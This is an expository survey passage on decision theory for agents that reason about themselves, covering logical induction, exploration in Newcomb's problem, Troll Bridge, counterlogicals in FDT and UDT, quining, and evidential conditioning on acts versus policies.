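An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for choosing when it lacks a proof. If it could assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved or refuted, it could be uncertain about its own output, much as Sophie was when she gave herself a 30% chance of one-boxing. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty.

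*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons we might be unsure what a computer will output even though we know its program. The input might depend on a coin toss that we didn't see. Or we might know the input, but the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation. We can resolve the first doubt only by looking at the coin, but we can resolve the second, which is called logical uncertainty, by thinking. An agent that knows its own source code and input is logically uncertain about its choice until it finishes deliberating.

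In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If some digit in the result of a calculation is even, that is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is even, even if she hasn't calculated it. A program's output on a given input is also a mathematical fact, so by these rules an agent can't know its program and input without knowing its act.

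### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities daily, while a separate theorem prover slowly produces proofs. They treat each probability as a price. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means the algorithm will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

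This weakens an older standard, which requires that nobody be able to guarantee a profit from an agent's bets. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit by knowing just one logical fact that the agent doesn't. Only an agent that knew every logical truth could meet the older standard.

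By meeting the weaker standard, a logical inductor learns to give probabilities close to 1 to any series of theorems that a fast program can list, often long before the prover reaches them. If no fast program can predict distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%, because otherwise a trader could keep buying shares in the underpriced digits. In the limit, the probabilities it assigns obey the usual laws. But these results only describe what happens eventually, with no useful bound on how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

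### What a logical inductor believes about itself

The formal language can describe the inductor's own program, so the inductor assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to recognise whether its current probability for a statement lies in a given range, with an error that shrinks towards zero. The guarantee has a small margin at the ends of the range, which fits Isaacs and Levinstein's point that nobody can tell two nearly identical credences apart.

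A logical inductor avoids a paradox that might seem to threaten any agent with accurate beliefs about itself. Suppose a friend with a brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10am tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, it will be false, and if you become confident that it is false, it will be true. A logical inductor facing a series of such claims learns to give them probabilities so close to 80% that no fast trader can tell whether they are above or below it. These probabilities are market prices, and a stable price always exists because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change.

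A logical inductor also trusts its later self. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later assigning that statement more than 95%, is at least 95%. By Löb's theorem, a consistent proof system can't have the corresponding trust in its own proofs, because it can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it.

### Acts the agent never tries

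Even with all these guarantees, an agent can go on making a bad choice forever. Suppose it chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. It uses a logical inductor to estimate the payoff given each act, and takes the bill with the higher estimate. It correctly expects $5 from the $5 bill but wrongly expects $2 from the $10 bill. It therefore takes the $5 bill, which pays what it expected, and learns nothing about the $10 bill.

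The market doesn't correct the mistake either. A bet on what the $10 bill would pay if the agent took it is void on every day that the agent leaves it, so a trader with enough money can keep the estimate at $2 without losing money. Because no trader can profit from the error, the definition of a logical inductor allows it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that a false belief about an untaken act can remove the feedback that would have corrected it. Unlike the earlier five-and-ten problem, this failure doesn't require a self-fulfilling proof.

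Exploration corrects the mistake. Once the agent sometimes takes the $10 bill and receives $10, anyone betting that it will receive $2 loses money. The agent can explore without randomizing, by following a rule of taking any act whose probability has fallen below 1%. When it has learned to prefer the $10, the statement "I will take the $5" is true exactly when the agent thinks it less than 1% likely, so the statement behaves like the claim about the brain scanner. Its probability settles near 1%, and the agent takes the $5 on about 1% of days without being able to foresee which. The agent loses little money this way with banknotes, but if one of the acts is disastrous, even a single trial may do too much harm.

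### Exploring in Newcomb's problem

An agent that explores can take one box in two ways, by choosing to or by exploring, and a predictor may be able to foresee one and not the other. Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's game repeatedly and occasionally does the opposite of what it has chosen. The predictor always foresees the choice. The payoffs are:

| | Usual act | Exploring, not foreseen | Exploring, foreseen |
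|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual one-boxer | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Habitual two-boxer | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

If the predictor can't foresee exploration, a learner that follows EDT ends up taking both boxes and earning $1,000 a round. If it usually takes one box, it gets $1,001,000 whenever it tries taking both, so it switches. The predictor foresees the new habit and leaves box B empty from then on. The learner then gets nothing when it tries taking one box, so it keeps taking both. If the predictor does foresee exploration, the same learner ends up taking one box.

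If the predictor foresees a share *f* of the explorations, a one-boxer that tries two boxes gets $1,001,000 − *f* × $1,000,000 on average, and a two-boxer that tries one box gets *f* × $1,000,000. For both agents, *f* only has to be above 0.1% for one-boxing to earn more on average.

A predictor's track record doesn't show whether she can foresee an agent's exploration. If agents explore 1% of the time, a predictor who foresees every choice except exploratory ones is right 99% of the time, and so is one who foresees everything but makes random errors in 1% of rounds. EDT learners end up two-boxing against the first and one-boxing against the second. Under the 1% rule, a predictor who knows only the agent's own probabilities can't foresee exploration, because the agent can't foresee it either, but a predictor with enough computing power to run the agent's program to the end can.

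The drift to two-boxing is the tickle defence in another form. The learner knows its habit, the predictor used nothing else, and exploration is random given the habit, so the act is no evidence about box B. But the drift depends on the learner taking its habit into account. Suppose instead that it starts as a one-boxer, explores 1% of the time and averages its winnings from each act over all past rounds. After it switches to two boxes, the rounds that pay only $1,000 pull down the average for two boxes, and it soon switches back. In the long run it chooses two boxes only about once in 100,000 rounds, rather like the Eve in Skyrms's model who never quite makes up her mind to take one box. It earns much more than the learner that takes its habit into account.

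Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that a learner that estimates the value of each act from rewards can converge only to a ratifiable policy. One-boxing isn't ratifiable if the predictor responds to the policy but doesn't foresee exploratory choices. The learner that averages over all rounds is consistent with this result because it never converges. It keeps returning to two-boxing, though very rarely.

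### Troll Bridge with probabilities

Exploration and the chicken rule both stop an agent from being certain that it won't perform an act. Demski's *Troll Bridge* includes a version of the bridge problem for an EDT agent that uses probabilities and a chicken rule. The payoffs are the same as before (10 for crossing safely, −10 for an explosion and 0 for the safe route). The agent follows these rules:

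- If its probability of crossing is zero, it crosses. If its probability of not crossing is zero, it doesn't cross.
- Otherwise, it does whatever has the higher expected value, and takes the safe route if there is a tie.

The troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that its probability of crossing was zero. The argument assumes that the agent gives probability zero to anything its proof system can refute, including claims about its own program. The rest of the argument is much the same as for the agent that relied only on proofs. If there were a proof that crossing yields −10, the agent's probabilities would respect it, so crossing couldn't have the higher expected value. The agent could then cross only because its probability of crossing was zero, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield −10. The agent's proof system can prove all this, so by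 Löb's theorem it can prove outright that crossing yields −10.

The agent takes the safe route because the proof leaves it no uncertainty to weigh. Demski thinks this mistake is worse than the earlier one, since an agent that assigns probabilities should be able to judge that its logic is very likely sound.

Crossing at random some of the time doesn't teach the agent that the bridge is safe, because Demski's troll counts exploration as a bad reason for crossing and blows up the bridge in those cases too. The argument against crossing still works when exploration is included as another possible reason for crossing. According to Demski, a learner using logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop. A logical inductor does learn to trust that its axioms won't yield a contradiction within any length of proof one can specify, but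 it still expects −10 conditional on crossing.

A simpler learner that never reasons about its own program can do better, depending on its starting beliefs. If it starts with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, it crosses on purpose, the troll leaves it alone, and it keeps crossing. If it starts with a low estimate, it crosses only when exploring and gets blown up each time. The logical agent ends up refusing to cross whatever it believed at first.

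*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes a way to block the argument against crossing the bridge. On a subjectivist view, an agent's beliefs about what would happen if it crossed only have to meet a few coherence conditions, as its probabilities do, and can differ from what it expects given that it crosses. A proof that crossing leads to disaster then doesn't imply that the agent won't cross, so the argument fails. This makes crossing permissible, but an agent could just as coherently believe that the bridge would explode. It is also unclear what would correct such beliefs if they were wrong.

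### Supposing that one's function has another output

FDT depends on suppositions of this kind. To evaluate an act, Fiona supposes that her decision function outputs it, even though the function has only one output, which may be a different act.

Logical uncertainty helps to explain why she might do this. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a 2009 outline of a forerunner of FDT, Yudkowsky imagines calculators on Mars and Venus that are both working out 123 × 456. In an ordinary causal graph, the two displays should be independent once we know the complete initial state of both machines. Yet if we haven't worked out the product ourselves and hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, we conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky infers that the graph needs an extra node for the unknown result of the calculation. Under his theory, an agent should choose as though it controlled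 the corresponding node for its own decision.

But someone who has done the sum can no longer treat 56,086 as a possible result. Demski and Garrabrant call suppositions about logically impossible cases counterlogicals, and point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover them. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a mathematician in 1993 could have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unexpected kind. Now that the theorem has been proved, its falsehood logically implies everything, including 1 = 2. The 1993 answer seems more sensible, but nobody has a satisfactory theory of why.

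Garrabrant and colleagues suspect, but have no guarantee, that a logical inductor has reasonable beliefs about such cases while the question is still open. If they are right, logical induction would give Fiona what she needs only until she works out her own output. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing the logical arrows in her graph. Yudkowsky's outline lists some of the gaps, such as how to handle computations that are only loosely correlated with others, or that reason about others without simulating them.

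He replies that CDT is no better off, because it takes its counterfactuals as given. In philosophers' examples, the story supplies the causal structure. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks CDT is complete. But we can often test a causal claim by changing the cause and watching what happens, whereas nobody can make a function give a different output for the same input.

It can also be hard to tell whether a predictor's reasoning depends on the agent's function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, as when a calculator occasionally makes an error. But we know which sum a calculator was meant to do, whereas a predictor who relies on a rough rule of thumb might be computing Fiona's function badly or some other function well. Fiona should take one box in the first case and may have no reason to in the second.

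Schwarz's objection to FDT's advice about blackmail raises a related problem. When Fiona has received a threat and considers refusing to pay, under FDT she supposes that her function outputs "refuse", and therefore that the threat never came, although she can see that it did. Schwarz would keep the threat fixed and let the prediction be wrong. A defender of FDT can answer that if the blackmailer is infallible and threatens only those who will pay, it is as impossible for someone to be threatened and refuse as it is for a sum to have a different answer. To suppose that she refuses, Fiona then has to give up either the threat or the accuracy of the prediction, and the two sides disagree about which. The defender's answer is less convincing if the blackmailer can make mistakes, because then it is possible, though rare, for someone who would refuse to be threatened.

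A commenter on Yudkowsky's outline offers a different kind of counterexample. You submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while a lone betrayer gets 6 and the victim gets 0. The other programs follow Yudkowsky's theory, and each assigns equal probability to facing its own kind or your program. If you submit a CDT program, they still cooperate, because cooperating has an expected value of 2.5 for them and betraying has an expected value of 1. Your program betrays them and gets 6, whereas a program following Yudkowsky's theory would have got 5. So a follower of the theory would submit a CDT program.

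Yudkowsky replies that his theory was meant for problems in which the payoff depends on what an agent decides and not on how it decides. He adds that the other programs might betray every CDT agent to discourage people from submitting CDT programs. But then it matters whose policy responds to whose, and he concedes he doesn't know how to settle that.

### Following whatever keeps its promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid these suppositions altogether. In their theory, acts that the agent doesn't take have no payoffs. The agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it chooses an act and estimates what it will receive. It also has a stock of hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a payoff. A rational agent has to meet two conditions:

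- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than what it actually receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the payoffs in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

This deals with the learner that wrongly expected $2. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get $10" promises more than the $5 the learner is getting, so the learner has to test it. The promise holds in every test, so the learner can't go on rejecting the hypothesis. The learner tests hypotheses because they promise high payoffs, and the tests need not be random. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction for each decision. Each hypothesis bids the payoff it promises, and the winner chooses the act, pays its bid and collects the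 actual payoff.

They also consider an agent offered a choice between a certain payoff of 1/2 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain payoff and 0 otherwise. No agent could both know every logical truth and always take the better option here, because whichever option it knew it would take, the other would pay more. Their agent learns that the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, and nearly always takes the 1/2. It doesn't regret missing the 1, because no choice it could have made would have earned it.

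In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box if the predictor foresees everything it does, including its tests. One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 every time, and by a theorem, if an option can easily be shown to pay at least some amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent will average at least that amount in the long run. If the predictor failed to foresee the tests, a habitual two-boxer that tested one-boxing would find box B empty, and the theorem wouldn't apply. But if the tests are part of a deterministic program, a predictor who runs the program will foresee them.

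Oesterheld and colleagues don't require an agent to randomise. Learners are commonly judged by how well they minimise regret, the gap between what they received and what another option would have given them. In problems like the one with the certain 1/2, only an agent that randomises can meet that standard, and meeting it can mean receiving less. Two of their agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they won't necessarily do so.

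The theory concerns only the long run, so it doesn't settle what an agent should do the first time it faces Newcomb's problem. It also limits self-prediction. Except in trivial cases, an agent that has to test every hypothesis a program can compute within a certain time limit can't itself run within that limit. So none of those hypotheses can predict the agent's choices just by running its program.

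## Not knowing which program one runs

An agent that can read its own program can, in principle, work out what it will do just by thinking. If it can't read its program, it can't do this calculation, but it can still learn about the program from what it does, because some programs would have acted that way and others wouldn't. The program is then a hidden fact about the world, and under EDT the agent's acts are evidence about it. People seem to be in this position too.

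Suppose a factory puts good batteries in robots that run program P and faulty ones in robots that run program Q. A robot that knows it runs P knows that its battery is good. It may be unsure what P will output, but learning the output won't give it any more information about the battery. A robot that doesn't know its program may take an act typical of Q as a sign of a faulty battery, and avoid the act for that reason.

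In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) put such facts into a hidden state of the environment. The agent can't observe this state, but its model gives the probability of each of its acts in each hidden state. In their version of the smoking lesion, a parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. Half of all agents have it, and 80% of infected agents pet a kitten if they meet one, compared with 20% of healthy agents. Petting is worth 1 and illness −10. EDT uses the probability of infection given the act, so it values petting at −7 and leaving the kitten alone at −2. CDT uses the overall 50% infection rate for both acts, so it values them at −4 and −5 and recommends petting.

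*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds learning agents on the same idea. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, and the agent updates on its own acts and observations. It must give every possible history a probability above zero, for example by giving some weight to a universe that behaves at random. If one of its hypotheses is true, its predictions of its own acts converge on its actual policy. The results it expects from any other act may then depend on hypotheses that its experience has nearly ruled out.

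Treating one's acts as evidence can also interfere with learning. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an idealised learner that predicts its acts and observations together. In one very simple environment, each observation repeats the learner's last act. They prove that for some sequences of acts, the learner never learns to predict the observations reliably. But they assume an adversary picks the acts, and they don't know whether the learner would ever pick such a sequence itself.

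### How a program can describe itself

It might seem impossible for a program to contain its own full text, since the text would have to contain a copy of itself, and so on without end. A technique called quining avoids this by using one piece of text twice, as an instruction and as data. An English version is:

*Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks:* "Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks:"

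Anyone who obeys the instruction produces the whole line. A program can do the same in three steps:

1. Its first part stores the text of its second part as data.
2. Its second part uses the data to reconstruct the first part.
3. It then adds the data itself, which is the text of the second part.

The program now has its complete text and can use it in any further calculation. *Self reference*, a set of lecture notes, describes this as an initial stage in which the program obtains its own description before starting its real task.

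Updateless decision theory (UDT), in its usual form, relies on quining to determine which parts of the world depend on the agent's choice. For each possible policy, the agent supposes that the program with its own source code carries out that policy, then estimates how well the world would go. If a predictor runs the same program, the supposition changes her prediction too, so nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are.

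### The anti-Newcomb problem

*Identity and quining in UDT*, an online post, argues that an agent shouldn't identify itself by its program alone. In the post's anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor ignores the player and simulates an agent following UDT in the player's place. She fills box B if that agent would take one box.

A UDT player recognizes that the simulated agent runs the same program it does, so it treats the case as the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both and gets $1,001,000, because box B is full whatever it does. The post adds that the UDT player would rewrite itself if it could, though this earns more only if the simulated agent doesn't do the same.

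The UDT player hasn't miscalculated. If its program took both boxes, so would the simulation, and the player would get $1,000. The mistake, if there is one, belongs to whoever built the player. A builder can choose which program to put in the player but may not be able to affect which program the predictor simulates:

| Program the predictor simulates | One-boxing player gets | Two-boxing player gets |
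|---|---|---|
| The player's own | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A fixed program that one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| A fixed program that two-boxes | $0 | $1,000 |

If the simulated program is fixed, the builder does $1,000 better with a two-boxer. The post's conclusion is that if the predictor simulated an agent following the correct decision theory, whatever that is, a player following the same theory should take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

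A commenter objects that such a player could have had $1,000,000, since the contents of box B depend on what the player's own theory recommends. The post's author replies that the correct theory is the one a rational builder would install. A theory that recommended one box here wouldn't be correct in this sense, because a builder could gain $1,000 by installing something else. This is the usual argument for taking both boxes, applied to builders instead of players. Someone who rejects it in Newcomb's problem could also reject it here.

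Another commenter doubts that the problem shows anything about UDT, because for any program one can invent a world that punishes it, for example by destroying whatever computer runs it. The author answers that in such a world the payoff depends directly on the program, whereas in the anti-Newcomb problem it depends only on what the player chooses. The author also describes a harder case, where the payoff still depends only on the choice but the predictor penalises any player who chooses as the correct theory would. A deterministic agent following that theory always loses. If the theory chooses at random with equal chances, no other player can expect to do better.

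### Knowing one's origin instead of one's code

The post's alternatives have the agent reason about its builder. The agent treats the builder as a program that outputs the agent's program, and considers how well the world would go if the builder had output something else. The agent must know where it came from, but for three of the proposals it doesn't need to know its own code:

- It can suppose, for each policy, that its builder produced a lookup table listing the act for every input. It then follows the best table.
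- If the tables would be too large, it can consider ordinary programs instead. It supposes that each one waits for as long as the agent spends choosing, and then runs.
- It can consider only programs that give a certain output on the input it has actually received. This is quicker, but it ignores what the agent would have done with other inputs, and so fails in many problems where that matters.

In the anti-Newcomb problem, an agent using lookup tables supposes that its builder produced a table for taking both boxes. That supposition doesn't change the predictor's simulation of UDT, so the agent takes both boxes. In the ordinary problem, the predictor simulates whatever the builder produced, so the agent takes only one box.

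The lookup table avoids a flaw in a simpler proposal, which supposes only that the builder's product gives certain outputs. An agent using that proposal might suspect that its builder produced a reasoner like the one the predictor simulates. Its choice would then be evidence about the simulation, and it could take one box again. A lookup table does no reasoning, so supposing that the builder produced one implies nothing about what a reasoner would conclude.

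A commenter worries that an agent that identifies itself by its origin won't cooperate with its copies. According to *Identity and quining in UDT*, it will if its builder and theirs are in symmetrical positions, or if somebody copied it after its creation. It needn't cooperate with an agent that has the same program by coincidence, because its builder's choice has no effect on that agent. Origin seems a better criterion than shared code, but it requires the agent to know how its copies arose.

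The proposals also don't remove the need to suppose something impossible. Wei Dai points out in the comments that an agent with more computing power than its builder could simulate the builder and find out what the builder produced. Supposing that the builder produced something else would then contradict what the agent knows. The author suggests judging the supposition with only as much computing power as the builder had. The author also concedes that it is unrealistic to expect a human programmer to give an agent a formal model of herself.

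### Code that depends on the policy

Jessica Taylor avoids contradictions of this kind by letting the agent's program vary with its choice. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020), she imagines a robot that learns its source code, takes one action and later wonders what would have happened if it had taken another. Its code could not have produced the other action, so Taylor concludes that the robot would have had different code if it had acted differently. Each program is one way of carrying out a single policy, so a different policy implies a different program.

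Suppose a robot running program P plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor who reads the player's program. Taylor doesn't discuss this case, but her proposal would work like this:

1. The robot considers two policies, one-boxing and two-boxing.
2. If it one-boxes, its program is one that one-boxes. The predictor has read that program and filled box B, so the robot gets $1,000,000.
3. If it two-boxes, its program is one that two-boxes. The predictor has read that program instead and left box B empty, so the robot gets $1,000.
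4. The robot takes one box.

P is therefore a one-boxing program, and in step 3 the robot was imagining that it ran a different program, Q. Under FDT, the robot would instead have imagined its actual decision function giving an output that the function can't give.

If a screen shows the robot its code before it chooses, its policy must cover what it would do on seeing other code. No robot could see P and take both boxes, since a robot with that policy wouldn't be running P. A robot that would two-box on seeing P but one-box on seeing anything else would see Q, take one box and get $1,000,000. So what the robot sees depends on its whole policy, including what it does afterwards. Taylor accepts that this gives up the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier acts, and makes such problems harder to analyse.

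Taylor's proposal gives the same answer as the builder in the anti-Newcomb problem. If the predictor has a fixed copy of P that didn't come from the player, imagining that the robot runs Q doesn't change the prediction, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The proposal also offers a way around spurious proofs. A proof that P one-boxes doesn't stop the robot from evaluating two-boxing, because a two-boxing robot wouldn't be running P. Taylor therefore thinks the proposal doesn't need the chicken rule.

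### Odd choices as evidence

Supposing that the robot had different code means supposing that its programmers did something different, perhaps for a reason that would matter to the robot. Taylor accepts that the supposition changes the past in this way. Abram Demski objects in the comments that the imagined world might then be so unlike the real one that its payoffs wouldn't help determine what the robot should do.

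His example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between a left path, which pays 10, and a right path, which pays 5. To evaluate going right, an agent that has learned to go left must imagine a program that goes right despite the same experience. The worlds most likely to contain such a program may be unusual. Suppose the right path would pay 100 in a tenth of them and 5 in the rest. The agent then calculates an expected value of 14.5 for going right, which is more than the 10 for going left, so it goes right and gets 5.

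Learning may not solve this problem. Demski imagines programs with a built-in exception, such as going right after ten turns if they have gone right at most 10% of the time. If some of these programs run in worlds with very high rewards, the agent will want to go right as they do whenever it has gone left for long enough. He suspects the agent could never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time, though he admits his argument is loose.

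Taylor replies that keeping the code fixed is even stranger, because the agent must imagine that a program which always maximises its payoff takes the worse path. She finds it easier to imagine that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser. But she grants that the more odd choices an agent makes, the more evidence it has that an unusual process built it, and that this resembles the smoking lesion problem. In the battery example, a robot might turn down a profitable act because only robots with faulty batteries would perform it, even though the act can't damage the battery. Demski found the proposal more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail.

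Another commenter suggests imagining the smallest possible change, a program identical to P except for its output in this one situation. Such a program could come from the same factory and have the same good battery, so most of the unwanted evidence would disappear. Taylor accepts this as one version of her proposal. But something must still have put the exception there, and she allows that an agent could be punished for having it in a problem like Troll Bridge. Her proposal doesn't specify which other program the agent should imagine, and that choice determines whether the agent behaves like a follower of EDT in the smoking lesion.

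### Conditioning on an act or on a policy

An agent that takes its behaviour as evidence about itself must also decide how much of that behaviour to include. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of EDT for agents that act more than once. With *h* for the history so far and *e* for the next observation, they use these probabilities:

- Action-evidential: P(e | h, next act)
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, policy from now on)

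In a longer version of the parasite example, the agent first decides whether to see a doctor, who charges 4 and cures any infection. If it doesn't go, a healthy agent always meets a kitten. An infected agent meets one 20% of the time and otherwise falls ill straight away. Going to the doctor is no evidence of infection. Out of 1,000 agents that don't go, the numbers are:

| | Infected | Healthy |
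|---|---|---|
| Meet no kitten | 400 | 0 |
| Pet the kitten | 80 | 100 |
| Leave the kitten alone | 20 | 400 |

Under both versions, an agent that meets a kitten will leave it alone. They disagree about the doctor:

1. The action-evidential agent considers only the act of staying away, which leaves a 40% chance of falling ill before meeting a kitten. In the other 60% of cases it leaves the kitten alone, and its chance of infection is then 20 in 420. Staying away is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. This is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor.
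2. The policy-evidential agent also takes into account now that it would leave a kitten alone. This makes infection less likely, and staying away is worth about −3.5. It doesn't see the doctor.

The second figure depends on the model giving agents that fall ill straight away a second act, which has no consequences. Only half of these agents perform the act named in the policy, so conditioning on the policy removes 200 of the 400 and leaves 220 infected agents out of 620. Without this second act, 420 out of 820 would be infected, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor too.

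The reasoning works better if the policy is a disposition that every agent has, whether or not it meets a kitten. Of the 1,000 agents, 100 infected and 400 healthy ones would leave a kitten alone. An agent that counts itself among these 500 has a 20% chance of infection, so skipping the doctor is worth −2, which is clearly better than going. The agent then decides not to pay for a cure because of how it would treat a kitten it may never meet.

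Everitt and colleagues prove that CDT doesn't divide this way in their model, because interventions on future acts give no evidence about the hidden state. This is consistent with the earlier point that policy-evaluating CDT takes one box, since that version lets the policy itself influence the prediction. Meulemans and colleagues chose the action-evidential version for their learners, partly because the policy version is hard to formalise in their setting. Wyeth and Hutter also condition on the next act, but note that this is arguably short-sighted, since the agent ignores what it intends to do later.

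Unlike an updateless agent, an agent that conditions on its policy can still change its preference after an observation. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a player of Newcomb's problem can look into box B before choosing. Under the policy-evidential version, looking and then taking one box is worth $990,000 beforehand, the same as taking one box without looking. But once the player has seen the contents, it recalculates with that knowledge and prefers to take both boxes. Because it can foresee this, it doesn't look.

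## Whether a case must say what the agent knows about itself

A short description of a decision problem fits many more detailed situations. The agent may or may not notice her craving, and the predictor may have scanned her brain or only read her diary. A description is well posed for a theory if at least one situation fits it and the theory gives the same verdict in every situation that does. It can fail in three ways:

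- It leaves out a fact that the theory needs, so the theory gives no verdict.
- It contains claims that cannot all be true.
- It fits several situations with different verdicts, and each reader takes her own version for the only one.

A description of predictor blackmail can omit a fact needed to determine what the agent should do. Suppose Eve follows EDT and knows that she is disposed to pay but sometimes acts out of character. She should pay only if the predictor foresees these lapses. Calling the predictor "reliable" does not settle whether it foresees them, so EDT has no verdict for her.

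The smoking lesion problem contradicts itself only when a reader adds the assumptions that everyone in the statistics follows EDT, knows about the lesion and has the same desires. These assumptions are easy to add without noticing.

In Newcomb's problem, readers may have different games in mind. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, describe two:

- In the one-boxer's game, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is given each choice, and the player controls how likely she is to make each choice.
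- In the two-boxer's game, the predictor controls how likely each prediction is, and the player controls how likely she is to make each choice whatever the prediction.

They prove that nobody can freely play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the player makes, and the player takes one box half the time. She then takes one box 99% of the time when the predictor has foreseen it, so her choice depends on the prediction, which the rules of the second game forbid. The only exception is a player who is certain what she will do, and EDT cannot assign a value to the option she is certain not to take.

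Wolpert and Benford think the paradox disappears once the description specifies the game. But Carl, who follows CDT, can accept all the probabilities in the one-boxer's game. He agrees that one-boxers nearly always find the million, but he doesn't use that fact to evaluate his own act. Telling him which game he is playing would mean telling him which probabilities to use, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about. So distinguishing the two games helps to explain why readers misunderstand each other, but it doesn't settle how many boxes to take.

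### Which verdicts depend on self-knowledge

The table gives the usual verdict in each case, followed by any self-knowledge that would change it. The blackmail case is the one with the termites.

| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box. Two if she is certain she will take two, or knows everything about herself that the predictor used | Two boxes, whatever she knows about herself | One box. Two if she learns that the predictor isn't computing her decision function |
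| Smoking lesion | Refrain. Smoke if she is certain she will smoke, or knows her desires almost exactly, or knows that she follows a theory whose followers smoke equally often with and without the lesion | Smoke, whatever she knows about herself | Smoke, whatever she knows about herself |
| Blackmail | Pay. Refuse if she is certain she will refuse, or knows her disposition and the predictor can't foresee lapses | Refuse, whatever she knows about herself | Refuse, whatever she knows about herself |

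CDT's verdicts never change here because one act is $1,000 better in every state. EDT's verdict can change in all three cases. FDT's verdict changes only in Newcomb's problem, where it depends on how the agent's decision function relates to the predictor's calculation.

This suggests that a description needs to specify something the agent knows about itself only if a verdict depends on it. By that rule, all three descriptions are complete for CDT and none is complete for EDT. But CDT has no general advantage, since in Death in Damascus its advice changes with the traveller's probability of fleeing, while EDT's stays the same.

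The rule requires little precision. In Newcomb's problem, an author could stipulate that Eve's self-knowledge leaves a gap of more than 0.1 percentage points between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing.

But a case may need more detail if the agent is unsure which theory is correct. Suppose Sophie has 10% credence in EDT and 90% in CDT, and weights what is at stake under each theory by her credence in it. With the usual gap of 98 percentage points, she takes one box. If self-knowledge reduces the gap to 0.2 points, EDT favours one box by only $1,000, while CDT favours two boxes by $1,000. After weighting, these become $100 for one box and $900 for two, so she takes two. Her choice changes even though EDT and CDT each give the same verdict as before. The rule therefore works only if its users count hedging as one of the theories under test.

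### Part of the case or part of the theory

Isaacs and Levinstein call the psychopath button and their version of the smoking lesion "underdescribed". They think that each name covers many different problems, and that their own details about Paul's and Susan's desires are only one way to fill in the stories. It seems natural to conclude that the agent's self-knowledge is part of the case, as the payoffs are. EDT uses all of an agent's credences, including those about herself.

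Huttegger instead treats self-knowledge as part of the idealised agent, because he wants to compare the best versions of EDT and CDT. He also leaves out the time and effort that real deliberation takes. On this view, a description of the case needn't mention that Eve knows her own desires, just as it needn't mention that she can add.

One reason to idealise her in this way, suggested by Ahmed, citing Horwich, is that an agent may seem unable to apply a decision theory without knowing her credences and utilities. Schwarz answers that the theories require only that her act have the highest expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, and it could have this even if she knew nothing about them. Isaacs and Levinstein add that a theory with no advice for agents who are uncertain about themselves would have none for "literally every decision every ordinary person ever made".

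It is also unclear how much an ideal agent should know about herself. If Eve knew everything about herself, she would know her coming act, and EDT could not assign values to the alternatives. She therefore has to know her desires but not her choice, and rationality alone doesn't seem to require exactly that. Even an ideal Eve might face a predictor who has noticed something she can't discover. Idealising the agent is a reasonable way to complete the description of a case, but it doesn't complete every description, and it leaves out Lewis's partly rational agents. An author who relies on this idealisation should say so.

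### Whether the stated probabilities are enough

Another answer is that the probabilities stated in the case are enough. If 99% is Eve's own probability given everything she knows, EDT recommends one box, and further details about her introspection can't change that. Neal's condition on Newcomb problems has this effect.

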